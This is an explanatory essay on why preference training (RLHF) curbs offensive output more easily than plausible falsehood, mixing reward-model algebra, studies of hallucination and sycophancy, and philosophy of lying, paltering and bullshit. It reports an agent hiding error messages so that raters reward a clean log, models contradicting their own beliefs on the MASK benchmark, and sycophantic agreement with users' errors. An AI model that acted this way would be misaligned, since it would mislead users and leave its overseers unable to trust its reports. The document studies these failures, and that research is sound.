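# Why preference training suppresses offensiveness more easily than plausible falsehood

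## How preference training works and what is being compared

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's judgments of which of several answers is better. These people are called raters, annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. The method became famous with ChatGPT in late 2022, and most researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have used it to reduce both text that insults or demeans the reader and false statements that sound right. A common view is that it removes the insults more reliably than the falsehoods.

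In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues chose not to focus on honesty because they believed that methods other than pure human feedback might train it more efficiently. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that training on human preferences may encourage plausible-sounding answers that please people but aren't faithful to the facts. Neither passage reports a measurement comparing offensiveness with plausible falsehood.

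### The stages of training

Language model training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a large base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then continued with unrelated remarks about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model that had also gone through the later stages of training answered in two tidy sentences.

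Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write example answers to sample prompts, called demonstrations, and developers train the network to predict those answers just as it earlier predicted web text. InstructGPT, the best-known early example of preference training, was trained on about 13,000 prompts at this stage (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

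The fine-tuned model then produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had about forty contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, so each prompt gave between six and 36 pairs. The contractors also ticked boxes for each answer, including one for made-up information and one for denigrating a protected class, but the next stage of training used only the rankings. Each pair therefore consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser, without the reason for the choice. As Lambert points out, the winner is only better than the other answers shown, and sometimes all the answers are wrong.

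From these pairs developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry rule, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the number that the reward model returns. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference in reward into this probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by one, the probability is about 73%; if it is higher by three, about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the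 reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No human looks at these answers. Developers do not let the model chase the score without limit, and the quantity they maximise has a brake built in:

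$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the probabilities of all its possible answers to the prompt $x$, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score when prompts come from $D$ and answers come from the model itself. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model has drifted from the starting model. It is the average, over answers from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original one. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. With $\beta$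 at 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times more probable is about 0.23 units of reward.

The model that maximises this expression takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation in reverse. Because the reward determines how much an answer's probability changes, that change can stand in for the reward. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry rule lets developers train the language model directly on the raters' pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

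The brake is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and can go wrong. To test how soon this happens, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The test detects overfitting, but an important limit here is that both halves came from the same pool of raters. If those raters overlooked a fault, neither reward model would learn to penalize it, and their scores would still agree.

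This recipe is now one part of a longer training process, so raters are one of several influences on a current model. According to Lambert's account, updated in September 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Developers also replace some of the human comparisons with other models' judgments, but they do not publish the proportion.

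### Offensive output and plausible falsehood

Offensive output is text that insults, demeans or is otherwise toxic to a reader. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a user who asks what to do tomorrow and gets back vulgarities and slurs. Researchers mostly borrow a working definition from Perspective, an automatic scorer of online comments, under which a remark is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used that wording, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used nearly the same wording in its instructions to models. The definition depends on how readers react, so judgments of toxicity vary with who the raters are and their cultural background, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* notes.

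"Harmful" is a broader term than "toxic". *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) defines harmful content by its consequences and notes that a rumour can be harmful without being toxic. Politely worded instructions for robbing a bank would be another example. Raters have trouble judging harm. Ouyang and colleagues first asked theirs whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked instead about content visible in the text, such as sexual or violent material.

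Offensiveness is a clearer contrast to falsehood than harm, which is a broader category. When Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for harmlessness, they invited raters to provoke the model into either helping with a harmful plan or using toxic language, and they put both kinds into one dataset. A model that became "more harmless" on such data may have learned to refuse dangerous requests, to stop swearing, or some mixture of the two. Harm also overlaps with falsehood, since a convincing false rumour is itself harmful.

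A plausible falsehood is a false statement that a reader without special knowledge or time to check would believe. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Nothing about "15 June" looks wrong, so a rater who had never heard of Kalai would have to search for his birthday to find the error.

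In the same paper, the model was asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three in ten separate trials, though anyone can see that the answer is one. Kalai and colleagues count both this error and the wrong birthday as hallucinations, the usual word for things a model makes up, but only the birthday is plausible in the sense that matters here. Plausibility depends on the reader and the time available as well as on the sentence. A layman may believe a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist would notice immediately. The common view would be much weaker if it covered every false statement, since raters can catch the obvious ones.

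Truthfulness also differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. A system with a mistaken belief can therefore be honest and untruthful in the same sentence. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measured honesty separately from the accuracy of beliefs. It first put models in a situation that gave them a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms to find out what they treated as true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to contradict those beliefs more often (the correlation with honesty was −0.60).

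A rater sees a model's statement but not its belief. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because they could not infer a model's beliefs from the outside. The question of what raters let through therefore concerns truthfulness. Honesty matters for a further question, whether training leads a model to assert things that it internally represents as false.

### Four claims in one

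The common view runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Raters catch offence more often than they catch error.
2. Reward models inherit the difference.
3. Language models trained on those rewards show it in what they write.
4. The raters' judgment is what causes it.

Studies of raters can measure the detection rate, which is the probability that a rater notices a given fault, but only if the experimenters know beforehand which answers contain the fault. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute. The raters in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but two people can agree on a wrong birthday. For error, a researcher can fix the correct answer independently of the raters (a gold label). The standard for offence depends on how readers react, so studies of offence tend to report agreement where studies of error report accuracy, and the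 two numbers can't be compared directly. Philosophical argument can give reasons to expect offence to be easier to notice than error, but it can't establish how much easier.

A formal argument from the Bradley–Terry rule shows how a reward model must behave if raters miss a fault. This can also be tested directly by comparing the reward model's scores for two answers that differ only in one fault. The usual accuracy figure is no substitute for this test, because it measures how well the model predicts raters' choices, even when raters have missed a fault. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), summarizing earlier work, says that reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

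Testing the claim about trained models requires measuring both offensiveness and plausible falsehood before and after each stage of training. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports almost no net change in toxicity across four small models, but an average fall of 25% in accuracy on a test of truthfulness. Most of that fall came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reward or comparison was used, so measuring only at the start and end of training would have pointed to the wrong stage. Raters' preferences may still have contributed, since the fine-tuning used answers that raters had chosen. Observing deployed systems shows how common each fault is today, but it is weaker evidence about training because many chat products run separate filters that stop bad text before a user sees it.

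The causal claim is the hardest to establish because falsehood has other sources. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats human approval as one of three complementary explanations. The others are a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input and a statistical account by Kalai and colleagues, on which a base model will make things up even if its training text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that most tests of models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. Their account does not involve human raters. They also cite evidence that preference training has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions,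 as one would expect if raters penalise the errors they recognise.

Telling these causes apart requires changing what raters can detect while leaving the rest of the training alone. Experiments that help raters check answers, or have models debate in front of a judge, come close to this. Rewards based on direct fact checks go further and remove the rater's impression from the reward. If falsehoods become rarer under such changes while the base model and the tests stay the same, the raters' judgment was at least part of the cause.

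## Formal argument: how a fault that raters miss changes the training signal

A reward model learns only from which answer raters chose, so a fault lowers an answer's reward only if it changes their choices. The invented example below illustrates how training suppresses a fault that raters usually notice, but makes it more common if they rarely notice it and the faulty answer reads better.

### One fault in one comparison

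Suppose two answers to a prompt differ in a single fault, such as an insult or a wrong date. The rater notices the fault with probability $d$, the detection rate, and then always picks the clean answer. Otherwise the rater goes by style and picks the faulty answer with probability $s$. The clean answer wins if the rater notices the fault, or misses it but likes the clean answer's style better:

$$P = d + (1-d)(1-s)$$

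Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model that fits these choices exactly must score the clean answer higher by $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. The table works through three cases with illustrative values for $d$ and $s$. Measured detection rates come later, with the studies of raters.

| Fault | $d$ | $s$ | $P$ | Reward gap | Odds of the faulty answer, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 3.66 | 0.026 |
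| Falsehood, sometimes noticed | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Falsehood, rarely noticed | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.46 | −0.16 | 1.17 |

Setting $s$ at 0.6 for the falsehoods assumes that they read slightly better than the truth, perhaps because an invented date sounds more definite than a careful answer. In the third row, the gap is negative, so the reward model scores the falsehood above the truth.

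The last column shows the effect of training on the language model. If training reaches the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derive, it multiplies the odds of the faulty answer against the clean one by $e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$, with $\beta = 1$ in the table. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model gives the insult rather than the clean answer 2.5% of the time, the first falsehood 42% and the second 54%, the same rates at which the raters chose them.

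Training favours the faulty answer whenever $P$ is below one half. Since $1-P = (1-d)s$, this happens when

$$d < 1 - \frac{1}{2s}$$

With $s = 0.6$ the threshold is one sixth, so raters must notice the falsehood more than one time in six for training to work against it. If $s$ is one half or less, raters who miss the fault don't favor the faulty answer, so the threshold is zero or negative, and missed faults can weaken the training signal but never reverse it. Above one half, the threshold rises quickly with $s$. If raters who miss the error prefer a specific wrong date to "I don't know" nine times in ten, raters must notice the error more than 44% of the time.

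Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 lets training change the model much more. The insult then practically disappears, and the odds of the first falsehood fall to 4% of their original value, even though raters preferred the truth only 58% of the time. The odds of the second falsehood rise about fivefold. A low $\beta$ can therefore suppress a falsehood that raters often miss, provided that their detection rate is above the threshold, but it makes the falsehood more likely if the rate is below it.

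### From two answers to many

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result of this kind in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees only part of what an AI agent did and fills in the rest from beliefs about what probably happened. In one example, an assistant installing software can hide its error messages, and the rater rewards this because a clean log looks like a sign of success. With unlimited comparisons, training selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater. If that behaviour is not the best available, the agent must make itself look more successful than it is, give up some real performance to make a good impression, or both.

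However, a rater who knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing what happened. In the small example, raters who knew how often confident dates are wrong would start to distrust them, which could push $s$ below one half and rule out a reversal.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extended the argument from two answers to many. They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but much of the algebra applies to any fault that an answer either has or lacks. Only comparisons between a faulty answer and a clean one can separate the two groups' rewards, so the result depends on the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the faulty answer, averaged over these pairs. If that average is positive and the reward model can match the raters' choices, faulty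 answers get a higher average reward than clean ones, and light training makes them more common.

The averages can mislead when training is stronger. Suppose a model can give one clean answer or any of ten equally likely falsehoods. Nine are like the third row of the table, and the tenth is glaring, with a reward gap as large as the insult's. On average the falsehoods score 0.22 below the clean answer. With a very strong brake ($\beta = 10$), the combined odds of a falsehood fall by about 1.6%. With a weaker brake ($\beta = 1$), they rise by about 6%, leaving the model slightly less truthful, because the glaring falsehood has almost vanished while the other nine have all become more likely. Shapira and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the direction of change depends on the strength of training.

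They tested part of this chain on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

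This is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap predicts the change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that missed errors cause the gap, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure what raters noticed. A rater may spot the mistake and still prefer the agreeable answer because it seems kinder.

### Where the small example breaks down

The example has one fault per comparison, but real answers often contain several. Suppose an answer makes two false claims, and a rater has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each. If the chances are independent, the rater notices at least one of them 19% of the time, just above the threshold of one sixth. Training would then discourage the answer with two errors but still favour the answer with one. But errors are often related. A rater who accepts that an invented battle took place will probably accept the invented general as well, so the second error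 adds little to the chance of detection.

The argument also assumes a single rater. Suppose instead that three people judge each pair independently and the majority decides. The truth's chance of winning falls from 46% to 44% against the rarely noticed falsehood and rises from 58% to 62% against the other, because voting strengthens whichever way the raters already lean. Letting the raters discuss each pair could work better. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three notices the rarely noticed falsehood. If the others take that person's word for it, and the majority decides as before when nobody notices, the truth wins about 53% of the time.

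All of this assumes that raters' blind spots are independent, but three people who have never heard of Adam Kalai are equally unable to spot a wrong birthday. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that averaging over more data reduces independent errors centred on a stable preference, but doesn't remove errors that push in one direction. They discuss this because of an untested hypothesis that stress may shift raters' judgments, but the same reasoning applies to shared ignorance.

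The example's most serious simplification is that it treats the reward model as a table with a separate entry for each pair of answers. A real reward model usually starts out as a language model and may encode the date that the raters didn't know. If raters catch errors on easy questions, the reward model could learn to score true answers higher and apply this to questions the raters couldn't judge, but it could just as well learn to score definite dates higher.

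When the reward model lacks the relevant knowledge, even perfect labels may not help. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to tell correct answers from wrong ones. For familiar questions, the training data contained equal numbers of each. For unfamiliar questions, one reward model was trained only on correct answers, and it later gave high scores to both correct and wrong answers to new unfamiliar questions. A second reward model, trained only on wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, gave low scores to both.

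Kang and colleagues found the same weakness in longer texts (short biographies and plot summaries). They took answers from GPT-3.5, had an automatic fact checker score them, and trained a reward model built on Llama 2 7B to predict the scores. The reward model rated answers on unfamiliar subjects far too highly. It had learned to give high scores to claims it could not check, even though its training scores came from the fact checker and not from human raters who might have missed errors.

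### An inoffensive answer is easier to find than a true one

That result points towards explanations that don't involve raters. One is that the model can produce something inoffensive for almost any prompt, even if only a polite refusal, but can't reliably give the right birthday unless it has learned it.

Rewards shift probability among answers that the model already has some chance of producing. Suppose the true date starts out 10,000 times less likely than a particular false one. Even with a reward gap as large as the insult's and $\beta = 1$, the true date would still be about 256 times less likely after training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified setting with a single prompt, that wrong rewards on very improbable outputs barely change the outcome of gradient training. So rewarding the right date correctly achieves little if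 the model almost never produces it.

But the model can also truthfully answer "I don't know" without knowing the birthday. In a plain-language summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Missing knowledge explains why the model doesn't give the right date, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

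Models sometimes hallucinate even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in 16–47% of hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the model had put substantial probability on the correct concept. The share rose with model size, so this problem doesn't simply go away as models learn more.

### Offence follows patterns that facts lack

A second explanation is that training against insults generalises more widely than training on individual facts. Readers can often recognise an insult from its wording and a little context, so training against insults in a few thousand conversations can teach the model something that applies to millions of others. Facts such as birthdays have to be learned separately, since learning Einstein's birthday doesn't help the model get Kalai's right.

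In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from an MIT lecture, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) contrast grammar with birthdays using Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Grammar has a compact description, so its VC dimension is lower, and a learner who has seen enough sentences can judge new ones. Birthdays have no such description. Knowing some people's birthdays doesn't rule out any date for the next person, so the VC dimension is large.

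Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, list politeness with grammar and spelling as patterns that a model can learn with few errors. They mention politeness only as an example and did not measure offensiveness. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) gives some indirect support. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 100 harmless and 100 toxic prompts, and counted how many responses to each prompt began with a stock refusal phrase. A single cut-off on that share accurately separated the toxic prompts from the harmless ones, which suggests that one learned tendency covers many cases. However, recognising toxic messages from users is a different task from avoiding insults in the model's own answers.

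The explanation also omits a pattern that training can use to reduce falsehoods, the model's own unfamiliarity with a subject. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to answer "I don't know" to questions it found unfamiliar, and it abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. They fine-tuned another model with the same number of "I don't know" answers attached to random questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. A model can therefore learn one habit that prevents many separate falsehoods. Correct birthdays are hard to teach because they follow no pattern, but a model can still be taught when to abstain.

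### Why models guess in the first place

Neither explanation accounts for why a model would guess when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues gave a two-part answer in their 2025 paper.

The first part concerns pretraining. They begin with a simpler task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off (one divided by the number of possible errors). Kalai and colleagues then proved that

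$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies in the simpler task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and errors. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off with the share of real text they make up.

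A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, unless it is badly calibrated. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because it rewards good prediction. If a model gave those statements too much or too little probability overall, it could improve its predictions just by rescaling their probabilities.

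The rule about birthdays that appear only once in the training text follows from this result, with small corrections. For example, with perfect calibration and 100 million training examples, 20% of which are facts that appear once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% rather than 20%.

The rule has limits. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no such statistical pressure for facts that appear repeatedly or for systematic ones such as arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of their bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Models have also been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most books and articles are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models may represent such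 facts poorly.

The argument implies that offensiveness and plausible falsehood arise differently in the base model, before any rater is involved. The model produces insults largely because its training text contains them. If developers removed every insult and every error from that text, the model would be much less likely to produce insults, but it would still make up facts such as people's birthdays.

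A model could learn to abstain after pretraining, but under right-or-wrong grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

In an experiment in the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%. Its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would therefore keep the original, which makes three times as many errors. Scoring that penalises wrong answers would favour the version that abstains when its answers disagree.

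Kang and colleagues showed that a scoring rule can teach a model to guess even when no raters are involved. They trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version abstaining also earned −3, and in the other it earned 0. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the models that earned −3 for abstaining guessed at random, while those that earned 0 abstained.

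So a scoring rule is enough to cause confident guessing. It is harder to say how much benchmark scoring has shaped any commercial model, because it acts through developers' many choices about data and training. This explanation also partly overlaps with the rater explanation, because raters who prefer a definite answer to "I don't know", and can't tell when the definite answer is wrong, are applying a scoring rule that favours guessing too.

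### Observations that would separate the explanations

Raters who miss errors can reward a wrong answer over a right one. Right-or-wrong grading never does this, although it can reward a guess over an abstention. The best test therefore uses questions that the model answers correctly before preference training. If the training led it to replace true answers with false ones, mainly where raters had missed the error, neither missing knowledge nor right-or-wrong grading would explain the change. Further training can also damage a model's knowledge by accident, so the test would need a second model trained the same way but with labels from an answer key.

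Another approach is to choose faults by how often raters notice them. Few raters would recognise an obscure coded slur, and nearly all would notice that an answer had named Berlin as the capital of France. If detection explains the difference, training should suppress the wrong capital and have little effect on the slur. If offence still disappeared faster than falsehood when raters noticed both equally often, something other than detection would have to be responsible, such as the broader patterns that offence follows.

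Researchers could also give raters the correct answers while keeping the model, the prompts and the rest of the training fixed. If the model then made fewer errors on questions whose answers it knows, that would suggest the raters' earlier misses had caused those errors. If it instead began to abstain on questions whose answers it doesn't know, the reward for guessing would be the likelier cause. If it improved only on the facts that appeared in training, that would fit the view that each fact has to be learned separately.

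## Philosophical argument: offence is felt, successful deception is not noticed

The worked example used invented detection rates, and its algebra gives no reason to expect raters to notice an insult more often than a falsehood. One philosophical reason to expect this is that people feel insults, whereas someone who believes a false statement doesn't know it is false. What this argument shows depends on what counts as deception, and philosophers distinguish several faults that people ordinarily treat as one when they talk about chatbots.

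### Lies, palters, errors and bullshit

Suppose a customer asks a camping shop's chatbot, "Will this tent keep me dry in heavy rain?" The tent leaks in heavy rain. The chatbot can read the shop's test reports, and for now we can treat their contents as its beliefs.

If the reports show that the tent leaks and the chatbot says it doesn't, the answer is a lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying means telling someone something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is with his cousins, but the guards find him in the cemetery. By this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

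Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a witness who saw a murder but, fearing the murderer, testifies that he did not, and who doesn't need anyone to believe him. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception* explains, Carson still calls this a lie because the witness warrants his statement, meaning that he guarantees, at least implicitly, that it is true. Jennifer Saul's definition also requires that speakers take themselves to be giving such a guarantee. Don Fallis's requires that they intend to communicate something false, or to break the conversational rule against doing so.

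A lie need not be believed, but a speaker deceives someone only if that person comes to believe something false. If a chatbot wrongly says that a tent will keep out the rain in a storm, it deceives a customer who believes it, but not one who has already read about the leaks. Most definitions also require the speaker to cause the false belief intentionally, although Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed for deceiving by accident.

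A chatbot can also mislead with true statements. If a customer asks whether the tent can cope with heavy rain and the chatbot truthfully replies, "It stayed completely dry inside in our drizzle test", the customer might well conclude that it can. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering and defines it as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. Saul's example is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", which was strictly true if the relationship had ended. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that described a fund's strong past returns but left out its high risks.

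Saul argues that misleading people is not in general better than lying to them. Even if the misled hearer shares responsibility for drawing the false conclusion, she argues, the speaker is no less to blame, just as a mugger is no less to blame when the victim has carelessly walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book, *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, finds the comparison unsettling, because a misled hearer has to form the false belief while a mugging victim needn't do anything. If Saul is right, training that merely replaced a model's lies with misleading but true statements would be little improvement.

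If the shop's reports wrongly state that the tent passed a heavy-rain test, the chatbot's "Yes, it will" is an honest error. If the reports contain nothing about rain, and the chatbot gives the same answer because customers like hearing it, the answer is what Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1988) calls bullshit. Its essence is indifference to how things really are. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't. The chatbot's answer would still be bullshit if the tent turned out to be waterproof. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is defective only because of how it was made. He also thought people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk about something they don't know. A model is in a similar position when its tests give no credit for "I don't know".

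The lie, the honest error and the bullshit are word for word the same answer, so even an expert on tents could not tell which one they were reading.

### The rater's own reaction

The argument that raters will catch offence and miss deception can be set out in four steps:

1. When an answer offends a rater, the rater's reaction is evidence that the answer is offensive.
2. When an answer deceives a rater, the rater holds a false belief and doesn't know that it is false.
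3. A rater with nothing else to go on will therefore mark down the offensive answer for its fault, but not the deceptive one.
4. So raters' choices are a fair instrument for measuring offence and a poor one for measuring successful deception.

Deceived people don't know they are deceived. McGinn discusses a related puzzle in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox*. Someone can easily fail to believe that it is raining when it is, but would sound absurd saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Wittgenstein remarked that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no meaningful use in the first person present. The blog post *Wittgenstein was wrong* objects that people don't fully give up a belief when they first recognise that it is false. That may be so, but the objection doesn't apply to a rater who hasn't yet recognised the falsehood.

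A rater can't identify a particular falsehood while she believes it, but she can recognize it later, and a better-informed colleague can recognize it now. Later outcomes and other people can therefore supply information that the rater's reaction doesn't. She can also believe that some of the hundred judgments she made today are wrong without knowing which, and that may be a reason to trust confident wording less.

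The larger difficulty is that the claim is true by definition. Deception succeeds only if its victims don't notice it, so we can't infer from the claim how many falsehoods go unnoticed. The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets offence that someone feels against falsehoods that nobody notices. A fair comparison would take all the insults and falsehoods a model produces and count how many of each the raters notice.

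Raters miss many falsehoods without being deceived by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes not knowing the capital of Estonia from wrongly believing that it is Riga. A rater who knows they have never heard of Adam Kalai may have no belief about his birthday. They may still pick the answer with a definite date, but unlike a deceived rater, they have reason to look the date up or report being unsure. The philosophical argument is strongest for raters who wrongly think they know the answer, such as those who believe a common medical myth.

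The argument also depends on raters acting on the faults they notice. In the worked example, raters who noticed any fault always chose the clean answer. Frankfurt observed, however, that people tend to meet bullshit with an irritated shrug and lies with outrage, perhaps because they are less inclined to take bullshit as a personal affront. An insult is a personal affront. If he is right, raters may forgive an agreeable answer even when they notice that it is empty, which would further weaken the training signal against bullshit. Frankfurt offered no data for his observation and left the explanation open.

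### Hidden insults and open falsehoods

Some offensive speech goes unnoticed. In *Dogwhistles, political manipulation, and philosophy of language*, Saul uses "dogwhistle" mainly for coded speech that politicians design so that most of the public won't notice the manipulation. Neo-Nazis, for example, use the number 88 to mean "Heil Hitler". If a chatbot suggested a username ending in 88, many raters would see only a number.

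Saul distinguishes overt dogwhistles, which part of the audience understands as a code, from covert ones, which influence people without their awareness. Covert dogwhistles often draw on racist attitudes that listeners consciously reject, and they would resist a more open appeal. Either kind can be unintentional, as when someone repeats a phrase without knowing its history. A language model might similarly pick one up from its training text.

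Raters are no more likely to react to a covert dogwhistle than to a successful lie. Some bias is also invisible in any single answer. If a model recommended worse jobs to people who write in a particular dialect, a rater comparing two answers to the same person could not see it.

Conversely, people notice some falsehoods immediately. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a servant tells an unwanted caller that the piano music she hears over the phone is only him dusting the keys. The caller isn't deceived, and a rater wouldn't be either if a chatbot said Berlin was the capital of France.

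Detection therefore depends on whether a fault is open or hidden, and both offence and falsehood can be either. The common view could still be right if most offence is open and most of the falsehoods that models produce are hidden. There is some reason to expect this. People usually want their insults to be noticed and their lies to be believed. A base model that imitates human insults will tend to produce noticeable ones. Its falsehoods can be hard to notice even if nobody intends it, since a model trained to predict text will give a wrong birthday in the same form as a right one. Dogwhistles are an exception because the people who write them want to avoid objections, and the size of that exception would have to be measured.

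If training removes the insults that raters notice, most of the remaining offence will be the kind they miss. A toxicity test based on the judgments of similar readers would not detect it either, so the model would look inoffensive when it had only stopped being openly offensive. Researchers can, however, check a false birthday against a public record, so part of any apparent difference between offensiveness and falsehood could come from how well they can measure each.

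### Judging offence to other people

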